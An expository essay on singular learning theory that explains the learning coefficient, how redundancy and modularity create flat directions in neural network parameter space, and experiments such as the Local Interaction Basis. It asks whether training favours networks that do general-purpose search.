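# Modularity, reuse and degeneracy in neural network parameter space

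## Flat directions, basins and the learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the data, is low. In a large network, a great many parameter settings reach nearly the same low loss. Some compute the same function in the same way, with small internal differences, while others work quite differently. Research on degeneracy concerns how much of parameter space, the set of all possible parameter settings, each kind of solution occupies.

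Suppose two networks do equally well in training. One chooses what to do by searching for a plan that reaches a stated goal. The other does no such search and instead uses many specialized circuits, each suited to one kind of input. If training is at all like drawing at random from the low-loss parameter settings, it will more often produce whichever kind of network takes up more volume in parameter space.

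In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) argues for expecting search on the grounds that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. The post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. The goal slot is the internal variable that supplies the search with its goal, so changing it changes what the network pursues. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) pairs the slot with a "goal-pursuing engine" that stays the same when the slot's content changes, and contrasts this clean arrangement with a messy one in which goals, beliefs and abilities cannot be separated. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, johnswentworth proposes aligning an AI by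 finding the slot and writing the desired goal into it, which requires the network to have such a slot.

Modularity and reuse might explain where the free parameters come from. A module is a part of a network whose internal variables affect the rest only through a few outputs. If two modules barely interact, it may be possible to change the inside of one without compensating in the other. Reuse means that one set of parameters does the same job for several tasks or inputs. If one subroutine serves ten tasks, the parameters that nine more copies would have occupied are free. A general-purpose search looks like an extreme case of reuse. Whether any of this holds up depends on what it means for a parameter to be free. The usual tool for defining this is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

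### Volume and its exponent

The basin around a solution is the region of parameter space in which the loss stays low. A free direction is a way of changing the parameters that leaves the network's outputs on the data unchanged. Every network of a given design has some free directions. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights coming out changes nothing downstream. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, called generic free directions like this boring. They don't help distinguish search from specialized circuitry, because both networks have them. Any further freedom that one solution has and the other lacks could distinguish the two.

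To measure the room, fix a loss scale $\epsilon$, the largest increase in loss that still counts as no change, and take the volume of all parameter settings $w$ that stay within it:

$$V(\epsilon) = \mathrm{Vol}\{\, w : L(w) - L_{\min} < \epsilon \,\}$$

This volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and the speed at which it does so is the interesting quantity. For any analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series near each point) the volume at small $\epsilon$ follows the law

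$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $m$ is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Up to the logarithmic factor, then, $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. A recent interpretability review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the reading that most researchers now use: a small $\lambda$ implies that more of the nearby settings reach similarly low loss, so the solution is more degenerate and, in that sense, less complex.

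Three simple loss functions show how the exponent behaves. Suppose there are three parameters, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is $w_1^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w_1| < \sqrt{\epsilon}$, whatever the other two parameters are, so the region is a slab of volume $8\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The exponent $\lambda$ is therefore $1/2$, and there are two free directions.

If the loss is instead $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ in the same box, the region is a cylinder of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and volume $2\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and only $w_3$ is free. The slab, which belongs to the more degenerate loss, is about 13 times as large as the cylinder at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and about 127 times as large at $\epsilon = 0.0001$. This ratio grows without limit as the tolerance tightens, which is why the exponent $\lambda$ comes first in the theory.

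The third loss is $w^4$ in a single parameter. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w| < \epsilon^{1/4}$, so the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The parameter is looser than a quadratic one but not free, since moving $w$ to 0.5 raises the loss to 0.0625. The usual test for flatness would count it as free. That test uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to count the directions in which the loss curves, and the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is zero. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that when every direction curves, the Hessian gives the right answer, $\lambda = N/2$ for $N$ parameters. Otherwise, half the Hessian's rank (the number of curved directions) is only a lower bound on $\lambda$. Each uncurved direction can add as much as 1/4, because at a minimum the first term that can appear along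 such a direction is of fourth order.

The logarithmic factor arises where sets of minima cross. For example, the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$ is zero along both axes, so from the origin either parameter can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The region with loss below $\epsilon$ is a cross whose arms thicken toward the center. Within the square $|w_1|, |w_2| \le 1$, its area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 1/\epsilon)$ for $\epsilon \le 1$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Crossings like this are the "singular" part of singular learning theory, and counting the free directions at a single point does not fully describe them.

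*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also interprets $\lambda$ in terms of bits. Halving an already small $\epsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve the error.

### The neighborhood of one solution

A loss landscape can contain both a search-based solution and a specialized one, and we cannot compare them using a single $\lambda$ for the whole space. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume to a small ball around one solution $w^*$, in which no point has lower loss than $w^*$. The exponent of that volume is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda(w^*)$.

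Widening the ball can lower $\lambda$ but never raise it, because the value for a region is the smallest value at any of the minima inside it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. Lau and colleagues use the example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, whose minima lie on two lines that cross at the origin. Away from the origin, the loss rises quadratically on either side of the line $w_1 = 0$, where the local value is 1/2, and as a fourth power on either side of $w_2 = 0$, where it is 1/4. A ball around such a point on the first line gives 1/2 until it is wide enough to touch the second line, and 1/4 from then on.

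The effective parameter count is twice the learning coefficient. If a model has $N$ parameters, of which $N_{\text{free}}$ can vary without any effect and the rest each contribute a quadratic term, then $\lambda = (N - N_{\text{free}})/2$ and the effective count is $N - N_{\text{free}}$. In Murfet's example, a loss with ten parameters is locally a sum of eight squares, so $\lambda$ is 4 and the effective count is 8. In the loss $w^4$, the single parameter counts as half a parameter. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proved a similar result for polynomial neural networks. For a technically well-behaved class of functions that such a network can represent, $\lambda$ is half the difference between the dimension of the parameter space and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries, so the generic symmetries account for all the degeneracy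 at those points.

A network can have fewer effective parameters than nominal ones even if the surplus can't be removed. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov objected that if so many parameters were really free, engineers should be able to distill GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into a network 10 to 100 times smaller, whereas in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a basin with half its directions flat would already be enormous, and doubted that free directions always line up with individual parameters. For example, at a minimum of the loss $(w_1 - w_2)^2$, moving both parameters by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, but changing either one alone raises it. Bushnaq's reply seems right, since the volume argument depends on free directions and doesn't require removable weights.

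### How small a difference in loss counts

The learning coefficient describes the limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. No real network reaches this limit, because the amount of data sets a lower bound on $\epsilon$.

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a distribution of weight over parameter settings, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. After $n$ data points, the posterior weight of a setting $w$ with loss $L(w)$ is proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$ times its prior weight. If prior weights are equal, a setting whose loss is $1/n$ above the minimum has about 37% of the best setting's posterior weight, and one whose loss is $10/n$ above has about one part in 22,000. So $n$ data points can clearly distinguish two settings only if their losses differ by more than about $1/n$.

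*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same scale from data compression. A sender first transmits a model, with its distribution specified to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, and then transmits the data in a code built from that model. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the first message longer and the second shorter. Their total length is shortest when $\epsilon$ is of order $1/n$, because the model that best fits $n$ points already differs from the true distribution by about that much, and the data cannot support finer distinctions. To leading order, this total is $\lambda \log n$ longer than the message from a sender who knows the true distribution.

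Among solutions with equal loss, posterior weight is roughly proportional to $V(1/n)$, which scales as $n^{-\lambda}$. In this sense, as *Patterning* (2026) puts it, $\lambda$ "determines which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives". With a million data points, a solution with $\lambda = 50$ outweighs one with $\lambda = 60$ by a factor of $10^{60}$, if the constants $c$ are equal. When the losses differ, one compares free energies, which add $n$ times the loss to $\lambda \log n$.

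A basin with a lower $\lambda$ need not have a larger volume at a given $\epsilon$. Narrowing a basin tenfold along 60 of its directions divides its volume by $10^{60}$ without changing $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, and they stress that the volume at a fixed $\epsilon$ does not. This makes $\lambda$ easier to reason about than volume, but a lower $\lambda$ guarantees a larger volume only once $\epsilon$ is small enough, and for two given networks nobody knows in advance how small that is.

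The exponent itself can depend on the scale. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the limit and define

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

which is the slope of $\log V$ against $\log \epsilon$ at the scale of interest. Their example is a single parameter with loss $L = c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is now a small number in the loss. The two terms are equal when $w^2 = c^2$, and at that point each of them is $c^4$, so the crossover lies at $\epsilon$ of order $c^4$. Well above it the quartic term dominates, $V \approx 2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and $\lambda(\epsilon) = 1/4$. Well below it the quadratic term dominates, $V \approx 2\epsilon^{1/2}/c$, and $\lambda(\epsilon) = 1/2$. (The published text puts the crossover at $c^{1/4}$ and has $c^2$ in the denominator of the second volume.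 Both are slips, and the two limiting values of $\lambda$ are correct.)

With $c = 0.1$ the crossover is near 0.0001. The coefficient is 0.29 with a thousand data points, which resolve losses to about 0.001, and 0.495 with a million. The same parameter therefore counts as roughly 0.6 of a parameter in the first case and 1 in the second. A network may likewise look highly degenerate at the scale its training data can resolve and much less so in the limit, so any claim that one design is more degenerate than another should come with a loss scale. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of $\epsilon$ as an open problem. One of their suggestions is to train the same network several times from different random starts and use the variation between the runs.

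They make a second change, to the loss. Two networks can have the same average training loss and still compute different functions, by making different mistakes, and a trained network is often not at a minimum of its training loss at all. The behavioral loss avoids both difficulties by measuring distance from the original network's outputs:

$$L_B(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert f_w(x) - f_{w^*}(x)\rVert^2$$

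Here $f_w(x)$ is the output on input $x$ with parameters $w$, and $w^*$ is the network under study. By construction, the loss has its minimum of zero at $w^*$. Bushnaq and colleagues define their effective parameter count as $2\lambda(\epsilon)$ for this loss. They add that the behavioral coefficient will be at least as high as the ordinary one, because matching every output is stricter than matching the average score.

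That inequality can fail when the network cannot fit its data. For example, suppose a model with one parameter $w$ outputs $w^2$ when the target is −1. The training loss is $(w^2+1)^2$, which exceeds its minimum by about $2w^2$ near $w=0$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The behavioral loss is $w^4$, so its $\lambda$ is $1/4$. When a network fits its data exactly, the two losses are the same and the inequality cannot fail in this way.

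### Estimating λ

Exact learning coefficients are available for few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows that a finite number of transformations is enough to compute the coefficient for any polynomial in two parameters. Language models have far more parameters, so exact methods are still a long way from handling them.

For larger networks researchers use the sampling estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. It starts at the trained parameters $w^*$ and lets them wander: each step follows the loss gradient on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and includes a weak pull back toward $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the way, suitably scaled:

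$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\log n$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ training examples. The scaling works because of a fact familiar from the physics of heat. Under noise of this kind a quadratic direction raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ however steep or shallow it is, since a steeper direction confines the parameter more tightly. A quartic direction adds $1/(4n\beta)$, and a free direction adds nothing. Multiplying by $n\beta$ turns these into 1/2, 1/4 and 0, the same contributions as in the volume calculation.

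Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose exact coefficients are known, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. Exact coefficients are not known for language models, so Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with compressibility instead. Using open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated $\lambda$ could be compressed less, and the relation was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to rank models, but gives less support for their absolute values. The sampler is also not guaranteed to converge.

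### Bayesian learning and short descriptions

All the theorems here concern Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings against each other. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space. Murfet said on the AXRP podcast that there is no rigorous justification yet for applying the theorems' predictions to gradient descent.

A separate gap lies between a low $\lambda$ and a short description. The case for search leans on compactness: one procedure replaces many, so the program is shorter. But $\lambda$ measures how tightly a particular architecture must set its parameters to get a function, and that can come apart from how simple the function is to state. Lau and colleagues built a model to show it, with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1:

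$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8)\, f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. Near $w = 1$, where the model computes the identity, the output changes in proportion to a small shift in $w$, so the squared error is quadratic and $\lambda = 1/2$. Near $w = 0$, where it computes the table, the output changes only as $w^8$, so the error grows as $w^{16}$ and $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table therefore has a far larger volume of low-error parameters around it than the identity does, even though it takes a longer program to write down. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the parameters of a real network act more like source code than like a setting that interpolates between two fixed functions. They think low $\lambda$ and short program length may be related for neural networks after all. Nobody has proved this, so for now an argument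 that search has a low $\lambda$ has to count the free directions in an actual network rather than rely on program length.

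## How redundancy inside a network creates flat directions

Counting the free directions in an actual network begins with its gradients. Take a network that fits its training data exactly and change its parameters by a small vector $\delta$. The output on an input $x$ changes by about $g(x)\cdot\delta$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output, the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. The error on $x$ was zero before the change, so the squared error is now about $(g(x)\cdot\delta)^2$. For a network with a single output and $n$ training inputs, the average loss is

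$$L \approx \delta^{T} G\,\delta, \qquad G_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x g_j(x)\,g_k(x)$$

The matrix $G$ is half the Hessian. Each entry of $G$ is the product of two gradient entries, averaged over all inputs. This average is an inner product, so the two gradient entries are orthogonal if it is zero. *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) calls the gradient entries features and concludes that, to second order, the number and size of a network's independent features determine how broad its basin is.

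Their example is a network with three parameters, $f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 \cos x$, whose gradient is $(1, x, \cos x)$. If the training inputs are spread evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the three features are orthogonal and their squares average 1, 3.29 and 0.5, so the loss is $\delta_0^2 + 3.29\,\delta_1^2 + 0.5\,\delta_2^2$. The loss curves in all three directions, so $\lambda = 3/2$. The basin is widest along $\theta_2$, which has the smallest feature. When the second-order approximation is accurate, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent features, and the sizes of the features affect only the constant in front of $\epsilon^\lambda$.

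Now suppose that the only training inputs are 0, $\pi/2$ and $\pi$. On these inputs $\cos x$ equals $1 - 2x/\pi$, so the network has only two independent features. For any $t$, adding $t$ to $\theta_0$ while subtracting $2t/\pi$ from $\theta_1$ and $t$ from $\theta_2$ leaves all three outputs unchanged. This free direction lowers $\lambda$ to 1, even though there are as many data points as parameters. The direction is free only on the training data, since the same change moves the output at $x = 2\pi$ by $-4t$.

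In the comments on the post, Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that "feature" just renamed an entry of the gradient. The example was also unusually simple because its output is linear in the parameters, so the gradient doesn't depend on them. Bushnaq replied that "feature" had its usual meaning, a function from the input to the activation (output value) of some neuron or combination of neurons. For small parameter changes, the gradient shows what a deep network would look like as a single linear layer. Bushnaq called the result a "suggestive hint" that inner products are the right way to measure independence, not a derivation.

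The formula for $G$ holds whatever its entries are called. But the objection matters to the question of search versus specialized circuitry. The gradient entry for an early weight combines the input to that weight with everything later layers do with the result, so a network with few independent gradient entries can still have many concepts.

The formula also depends only on curvature. For example, a network with two weights in series outputs $w_1 w_2 x$. If the correct output is zero, both gradient entries vanish at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, so $G$ is zero, both parameters look free, and the formula gives $\lambda = 0$. But the loss is proportional to $w_1^2 w_2^2$, the crossing loss from the previous section, so $\lambda$ is actually 1/2.

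### Discarded information

A few months earlier, Hebbar (2022) had studied the same gradients input by input in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. Each training input contributes one vector $g(x)$, which Hebbar calls its behavioral gradient. With $N$ parameters and $k$ training inputs, holding every output fixed normally constrains $k$ dimensions and leaves $N-k$ free. More dimensions can be free only if the behavioral gradients are linearly dependent.

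Hebbar proposed that such dependence usually arises because the network discards information. If two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, every later weight affects them in the same way, so their behavioral gradients can differ only in the earlier weights. This makes dependence more likely, especially when it happens in an early layer. A ReLU that outputs zero on an input adds to the effect by blocking the gradient to the weights that feed it.

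Rohin Shah found the name "information loss" a little sketchy. Becker-Kahn agreed that losing information early can produce dependent gradients, but questioned whether dependent gradients imply lost information. The cosine example shows that they need not, because the network has a free direction even though its feature $x$ distinguishes the three inputs by taking a different value on each.

In Hebbar's own experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of the flat region was a poor predictor of which solution training found. In further runs, adding surplus parameters made training less likely to find a solution whose Hessian had extra flat directions, perhaps because less flat basins became more plentiful. These networks are tiny, and Hebbar admitted to being confused by the results, but they do count against assuming that training simply favors solutions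 with more flat directions. Hebbar later abandoned the exact version of the claim for practical networks but thought an approximate one might be salvageable.

### Three kinds of redundancy

In their 2024 work on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues look inside the network for the causes of dependent gradients. A weight $W_{ij}$ carries the activation $f_j$ of neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer, whose total input is $p_i = \sum_j W_{ij} f_j$. By the chain rule,

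$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial p_i}\; f_j$$

Each gradient entry is the product of a forward activation and a backward gradient, which measures how much the output changes when neuron $i$'s input changes. Redundancy in either factor can create flat directions.

Suppose that some linear combination of a layer's activations is zero on every training input, $\sum_j c_j f_j(x) = 0$. Adding $t c_j$ to each incoming weight $W_{ij}$ of a neuron $i$ in the next layer then changes that neuron's input by $t \sum_j c_j f_j(x)$, which is zero for every $t$. This works separately for each neuron in the next layer, so each linear dependence gives as many flat directions as that layer has neurons. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation and the next layer has 100 neurons, there are 100 flat directions. Each one raises a next-layer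 neuron's weight from one of the two and lowers its weight from the other by the same amount.

Exact dependence is rare in real networks, but near-dependence also creates nearly flat directions. If the activations typically vary by $\sigma$ along some direction, changing a weight on that direction by $t$ raises the loss by order $t^2\sigma^2$. The weight can therefore move by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}/\sigma$ while raising the loss by only about $\epsilon$. When $\sigma$ is below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, the weight can move by more than 1, so it is effectively free. For example, a direction with $\sigma = 0.01$ is effectively free with a thousand data points, where $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is about 0.03, but not with a million, where $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.001.

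As in the cosine example, a new input may break the dependence, and then the supposedly free weights affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls weights toward zero, helps. The training data doesn't constrain these weights, so they shrink, and the unfamiliar direction then has little effect on the trained network's output.

Linear dependence among the backward gradients also creates flat directions in the Hessian, but these directions are fully free only when the higher-order terms vanish too. Suppose $\sum_i b_i\, \partial\,\text{output}/\partial p_i = 0$ on every training input. Adding $t b_i$ to the weights $W_{ij}$ from a given neuron $j$ then leaves the output unchanged to first order. There is one such direction for each neuron $j$, so the Hessian has as many additional flat directions as the earlier layer has neurons.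 Changing a weight does not affect the activations feeding into it, but it can change the backward gradients, so the dependence may not hold after the change. For example, if the later layers square the input $p = wx$, the backward gradient is $2p$, which is zero at $w = 0$. The Hessian is flat there, but with a target of zero the loss grows as $w^4$, and $\lambda$ is 1/4.

The remaining source of redundancy is the ReLUs. Two ReLU neurons are synchronized if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. On each training input, a block of $s$ synchronized neurons either passes all its preactivations through unchanged or outputs only zeros. The block acts linearly in both cases, so one can mix its neurons by multiplying the incoming weights by an invertible $s \times s$ matrix $C$ and the outgoing weights by $C^{-1}$. If $C$ has no negative entries, the mixed neurons switch on and off exactly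 as the originals did, and the two multiplications cancel. Since $C$ has $s^2$ entries, the block has $s^2$ free directions.

Four neurons that all fire on different inputs form four blocks of one, with $1+1+1+1 = 4$ free directions. These are the rescalings that every ReLU network has. If the neurons form two synchronized pairs, there are $4+4 = 8$ free directions, and if all four are synchronized, there are 16. When every neuron in a layer is synchronized and all layers are $d$ neurons wide, the weight matrices on either side of the layer affect the output only through their product. Together they hold $2d^2$ parameters, of which $d^2$ are free. The same is true of a layer with no ReLUs. Passing variables through a layer without computing anything new therefore adds no effective parameters.

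The count $s^2$ assumes that the inputs to the block are linearly independent. When they span only $r$ dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues replace $s^2$ with $r^2$ to avoid double-counting the freedom that dependent activations already provide. But $r^2$ is too small. Four synchronized neurons with identical inputs have $r = 1$, so $r^2 = 1$, yet one can still rescale each of the four separately. Those rescalings change incoming weights, while the freedom from dependent activations lies entirely in the outgoing weights, so the two don't overlap. The count should be $sr$, which is 4 in this example and equals $s^2$ when the inputs are independent.

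Similar mixing is possible in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention heads move information between positions in a text. If two heads in a layer attend to the same positions on all the training data, mixing them adds $2d_{\text{head}}^2$ free directions, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of a head. For heads of width 64, that is 8,192 directions.

Some of these sources add far more flat directions than others. In layers 1,000 neurons wide, one dependence among the activations frees 1,000 parameters, while synchronizing two neurons adds only two directions to the rescalings they already had. Computing fewer distinct variables seems an easier way to get a low $\lambda$ than synchronizing a few neurons, unless the synchronized blocks are very large. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact synchronization to be common, and they don't claim that their list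 covers all the degeneracy in real networks.

### Sparse interactions and sparse weights

Redundancy also affects how simply one can describe a network. Interaction sparsity means that few pairs of a network's internal variables affect one another. These variables can be single neurons or any other set of directions that together describe a layer's activations, called a basis. Suppose two quantities $u_1$ and $u_2$ pass through a linear layer without mixing, but the neurons before the layer hold $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$, while those after it hold $u_1$ and $u_2$. All four weights between the neurons are nonzero, but only two interactions remain if we describe both layers by $u_1$ and $u_2$.

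Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero in the neurons' own basis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse language models by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest set of neurons and connections that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks, and found sets about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, which is far less common in ordinary models.

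None of this shows that training tends toward sparse weights by itself, because Gao and colleagues had to impose the zeros. For a model of a given total size, more zeros also meant worse predictions. And a weight that the training procedure holds at zero is constrained, so it is not a free parameter.

Bushnaq and colleagues connect degeneracy to sparse interactions by using up the freedom. If a neuron's activation is a combination of other activations in its layer, one can fold its outgoing weights into theirs and set its own to zero. This removes one interaction for each parameter that the dependence had freed. For a synchronized block, one changes the basis instead. Suppose two synchronized neurons each receive signals from the same two neurons, with weights

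$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because the block acts linearly, we can multiply by the inverse of this matrix and describe the block by two new variables that each depend on only one of the two signals, which reduces the number of interactions from four to two. In general, a block of $s$ neurons loses $s^2 - s$ interactions, one for every free direction beyond the generic rescalings. Repeating both steps from the first layer to the last gives a description of the whole network in which at least one interaction is missing for each non-generic free direction of these two kinds. The proof does not cover dependence among backward gradients.

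This inference goes from a degenerate network to a sparse description of it, and the reverse inference can fail. Suppose that each of 100 neurons feeds exactly one of the 100 neurons in the next layer, that their activations are independent, that no two neurons fire on the same inputs, and that each neuron in the next layer affects the output in its own way. Then the interactions are extremely sparse, since 9,900 of the 10,000 weights are zero, but raising any of those weights sends a new signal to the next layer and changes the output. So finding sparse interactions in a trained network would not show that the network is degenerate, let alone that the sparsity caused the degeneracy. Inferring degeneracy from weak interaction requires a separate argument about modules.

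### The Local Interaction Basis experiments

If trained networks are degenerate in these ways, removing the redundancy should leave a sparser description. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a practical version of this idea in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their method first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to rank directions by how much a layer's activations vary along them, and drops those with almost no variation. It then drops the directions that have no effect on the next layer, and rotates the rest so that each should interact with as few directions in the next layer as possible. The theory behind the basis assumes that one can average activations and backward gradients separately, and that no layer has more features than dimensions.

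The sparsity proof covers dependent activations and synchronized neurons, but the basis used in the experiments removes dependent activations and dependent backward gradients, so the experiments don't test the proof. The researchers also didn't prove that the rotation gives the sparsest interactions for a whole dataset.

To measure sparsity, they estimated the strength of every interaction between adjacent layers, then deleted interactions, starting with the weakest, until performance fell below a set threshold. They deleted each interaction by recomputing the receiving feature as if the sending feature were zero, while leaving the sending feature's effect on all other features unchanged. They compared the results with those from PCA alone.

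The simplest test was modular addition. Five small transformers with different random starting weights learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, and all reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained on this task usually represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so there is a known structure to look for. To keep 99.9% accuracy, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the ReLU layer in only three. In the middle of the network, the new basis had about three features with no apparent use over the five models, compared with about 14 for PCA. A clustering algorithm mostly separated the frequencies in one hand-picked model, but not reliably in the others.

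The results were clearer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The five networks each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and the new basis was sparser than PCA in every layer. Keeping just 25 interactions between each pair of layers, out of roughly 3,600 possible between the hidden layers, left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Manually setting that direction to its average value for the true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. But the networks were weak classifiers, scoring between 46.6% and 48.4%, not far above the 41% that a simple linear method gets from raw pixels, so there may not have been much complicated computation to untangle.

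The method did little on language models. In GPT2-small, a model with 85 million parameters, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. PCA did nearly as well, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe 0.1 as a relatively large increase and an arbitrary threshold. The main stream of activations in GPT2-small is 768 wide, so even 5% of the possible pairs is tens of thousands of interactions. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where most of the team worked, reported a slight gain in sparsity over PCA for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, and none for GPT2-small. It reported no modules in either.

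The team is suspicious of the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models represent more features than that with shared neurons, no rotation of the activations can separate them all. The later paper *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Farnik and colleagues trained one on the inputs to a layer and another on its outputs, with a penalty on the derivatives that link the two sets of features. In the language model Pythia-410m, this made the links much sparser than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, with little loss of accuracy.

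A penalty on interactions will naturally produce fewer of them, but Farnik and colleagues got much less sparsity when they applied the same method to transformers with randomly reset weights. This suggests that training creates some of the sparse structure. The failure on GPT2-small therefore looks more like a problem with the choice of basis than a sign that language models have no sparse description. The result is still weak evidence about $\lambda$, because a missing interaction need not come with a free parameter, as the layer of 100 neurons shows.

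## Why weakly coupled modules might lower the learning coefficient

John Wentworth gave an intuitive version of the argument in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022). If two modules each do a lot of internal computation but pass only a few variables between them, there should be many ways to rearrange the inside of a module without changing what it passes on. These rearrangements leave the network's behavior, and therefore its loss, unchanged, so a modular network should have many free directions in parameter space. Wentworth meant the argument to guide research and thought it far too abstract to look for directly in a trained network. One would first have to define a module and a change to its inside, and parameters may not line up neatly with modules. The research it was meant to guide began at AI Safety Camp 2022 with Wentworth as mentor, and *Selection Theorems* collects the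 team's posts on how to measure modularity and what selects for it.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes did not share the intuition. He argued that the whole network can be treated as a single module, which also has a lot going on inside, so there should be many ways to rearrange it without changing its outward behavior. Bushnaq agreed and said that one would still have to show that two modules with $n/2$ parameters each have more freedom than one undivided network with $n$. At first sight the opposite seems more likely, because the modular network has to produce particular behavior in two places rather than one, and every such requirement takes freedom away.

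Bushnaq still expected a connection, because modularity seems related to abstraction, abstraction to generality, and generality to broad basins. This is a looser argument, with no count of free directions. In their 2024 work on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues asked whether the freedom in one module interferes with the freedom in another, where previously they had asked how much freedom each module has.

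### Free directions that interact

Free directions are non-interacting if moving along one leaves the others free. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2$ in three parameters, $w_2$ stays free whatever the value of $w_3$, and they span a plane of zero loss.

The crossing loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero along both axes, so at the origin either parameter is free to move. These two free directions interact, because once one parameter has moved, the other is no longer free. Counting both directions as free would give an effective parameter count of 0, but the true count is 1.

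The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is an intermediate case. It is zero on the same cross, but its learning coefficient is 1/4, so its effective count is 1/2 and the two free directions together reduce the count by 3/2. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the effective count is lowest when none of the free directions interact, provided the set of free directions is held fixed.

### Two modules that share nothing

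Suppose a network consists of two modules side by side. The first reads one part of the input and produces one part of the output, and the second does the same with the remaining parts. The parameters then fall into those inside the first module ($\theta_1$), those inside the second ($\theta_2$), and those through which one module could influence the other. I will call the last group the cross-module parameters. In this network they are all zero, and for as long as they stay there the loss is a sum:

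$$L = L_1(\theta_1) + L_2(\theta_2)$$

No term in the loss contains both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so a free direction in one cannot interact with a free direction in the other. Each module's free directions therefore stay free in the full network, and the learning coefficients add, giving $\lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$.

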